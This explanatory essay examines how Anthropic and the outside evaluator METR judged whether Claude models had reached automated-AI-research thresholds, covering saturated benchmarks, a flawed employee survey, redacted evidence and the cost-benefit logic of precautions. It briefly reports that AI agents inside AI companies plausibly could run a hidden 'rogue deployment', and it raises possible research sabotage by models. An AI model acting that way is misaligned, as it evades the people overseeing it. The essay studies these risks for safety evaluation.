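Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research. To pass one of them, the model had to make low-level code run 300 times faster, which represented 40 hours of expert work. It reached 427 times with experimental supporting software, more than twice its result with the standard setup. Anthropic concluded that most of these tests no longer helped to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and that it couldn't tell how far below the threshold Opus 4.6 was.

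The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees. Anthropic asked whether, with three months of improvements to its software and tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 of 16.

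Anthropic had some reason to question those five answers. Several of the five had also said that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Employees also described some of the model's specific weaknesses, such as losing track of large codebases and struggling to revise a plan after getting new information.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless finds serious problems with the survey:

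- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who saw none.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
- The survey opened by telling employees that it would help decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. The key question was in a table about abilities that Anthropic didn't expect to see.

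One of the five also never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agree, up to about 17% of the staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help if most employees misjudge the model in the same direction. METR doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, partly because of its experience with uplift studies.

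METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. This is good evidence, but Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use before the release. A developer that plans to rely on such evidence is testing the model's safety by releasing it.

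Some of the other safety tests still set an upper limit for Opus 4.6. In one trial, experts used the model to plan a difficult virology procedure, and their plans averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as a warning sign. It had recently lowered that threshold from 4.5, which makes the warning harder to trigger, but 6.6 is above both thresholds.

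### What Anthropic has relied on since

For some later models, Anthropic has argued by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes that the model doesn't exceed the abilities of the company's most capable model. This avoids repeating the whole argument for each release, but it works only if Anthropic has judged the most capable model correctly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, rates the risk from automated AI research as low. It gives three reasons: the model was well below the company's human researchers and engineers, it sped up research in line with current trends, and METR's outside testing was consistent with this. The second reason is the weakest, because if progress is already fast, a model can stay on the trend and still cross a threshold.

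METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2, released in November, probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. METR drafted the summary containing this judgment, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

### Will any current benchmark still set a limit in 2027?

Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher giving a personal view, treated Opus 4.6 as an example of a general problem. In early 2025, Chan argued, people could still point to particular benchmark scores as limits on what models could do. A year later, models had nearly exhausted METR's task suite, many academic benchmarks and Anthropic's own tests. New tests cost more each time, and models may saturate them before the tests are finished. Chan therefore thought that if progress continued at the same rate, benchmarks from 2026 or earlier would probably be unable to rule out dangerous abilities by mid-2027.

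Events since then mostly support this forecast. AISI can no longer use its hardest simulated network to set an upper limit on models' hacking ability. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the 27-hour time horizon it reported in November will grow to about 108 hours by late June 2027.

Some benchmarks from 2026 will probably still be hard by then, such as the unsolved conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. But a model could break into a hospital's computers without being able to resolve any of those conjectures, so a low score there rules out few dangerous abilities. Chan's forecast could therefore come true even if many benchmarks remain unsaturated. The best evidence against it would be that models still fail a test close to the dangerous ability. METR's task of designing a new AI evaluation might be such a test, because a model that can't do this probably can't automate all of AI research.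 However, METR already rates the best model as borderline on that task.

Chan also makes a more basic objection, that the search for better tests assumes models aren't yet dangerous and that a good enough measurement would confirm this. If models' abilities keep growing, they will at some point include the dangerous ones, and a correct measurement will no longer be reassuring. Developers who build a harder test every time a model passes one could miss that point, since they can nearly always find something a model can't do.

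### Better surveys and outside forecasts

Chan considers several substitutes for benchmarks. Uplift studies measure real effects, but they usually take too long to inform a decision about the newest model. Surveys are faster, and some of the faults in Anthropic's survey are easy to fix. METR recommends using neutral wording, surveying more people, and either offering answers such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people give their own percentage. Outsiders may still distrust a company's survey of its own employees.

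Forecasters outside the company have less reason to want a particular answer, but they also know less about what is happening there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected research this year to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. After studying Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that research was going about twice as fast. One miss doesn't show that forecasts are generally too low, but a safety decision based on Greenblatt's forecast would have assumed much slower progress than METR later estimated.

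### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn with access to a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

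METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate depends a good deal on the analysis:

| Basis for the estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
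| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

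METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported early signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

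Even with its access, METR still faced the problems with benchmarks. Its main public figure comes from benchmark scores, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. But METR also had interviews and internal data, which provided evidence that a test of the finished model can't.

Most of that other evidence is secret. According to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is legitimate, but the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most.

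Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. This may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that it was very uncertain how to combine them.

The assessors also depended on the company's cooperation. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

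Assessors in this position can still publish conclusions that companies won't like. Earlier in the year, METR published a report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

### When the measurement is close to the threshold

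Better information doesn't necessarily settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a higher factor plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

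METR's later confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't triggered one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

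These people mostly disagree about what should count as crossing a threshold, not about whether progress has sped up. A more precise benchmark wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Anthropic could reduce such disputes by stating in advance which measure it will use and what it will do if the margin of error includes the threshold.

### Assuming that the ability is present

A developer can also stop trying to prove that a model lacks an ability and add protections as if the model had it. For example, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with protections against chemical and biological misuse, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities." CB-1 means that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

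Anthropic took a similar approach to automated research with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a report explaining how the model might cause harm by pursuing its own goals and what would prevent this. Anthropic had already committed to writing such a report for every leading model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on a difficult and subjective judgment of ability. The survey's weakness therefore mattered less.

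Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the model has the ability. H is the net harm that extra protections would prevent if it does, and C is what they would cost if it doesn't. Adding the protections is better on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C/(C + H). If the two mistakes are equally costly, the developer should add protections once p passes 50%. Only in that case would the lowest answer in Anthropic's survey, a chance below 50%, be precise enough. If wrongly denying the ability is 49 times as costly, the cutoff is 2%. In the earlier example, a failed test lowered the chance to 0.7%, so the developer could do without the protections. A saturated test left it at 10%, which is well above the cutoff even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

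If a developer wrongly assumes that a model has a dangerous ability, researchers may lose some of the help it could give them in studying diseases or fixing security flaws. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's safeguards block some harmless requests, and it gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions in biology and cybersecurity.

Wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability could lead to an attack that nobody can undo. For automated research, Anthropic warns that AI progress could become so fast that the company's present methods of assessing and reducing risk are no longer workable.

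A developer that assumes its model has a dangerous ability still has to show that its protections work. If a model might be able to sabotage research, safety depends on whether it would try and whether anyone would notice. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models behave.

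The cost of caution also depends on the protection. Writing a risk report or adding a filter costs little compared with the damage from a biological attack, so either makes sense even when p is small. A company that pauses development of a more capable model could lose its lead over competitors. The company estimates p, H and C itself. It would bear much of C, while most of H would fall on people who have no say in the decision.
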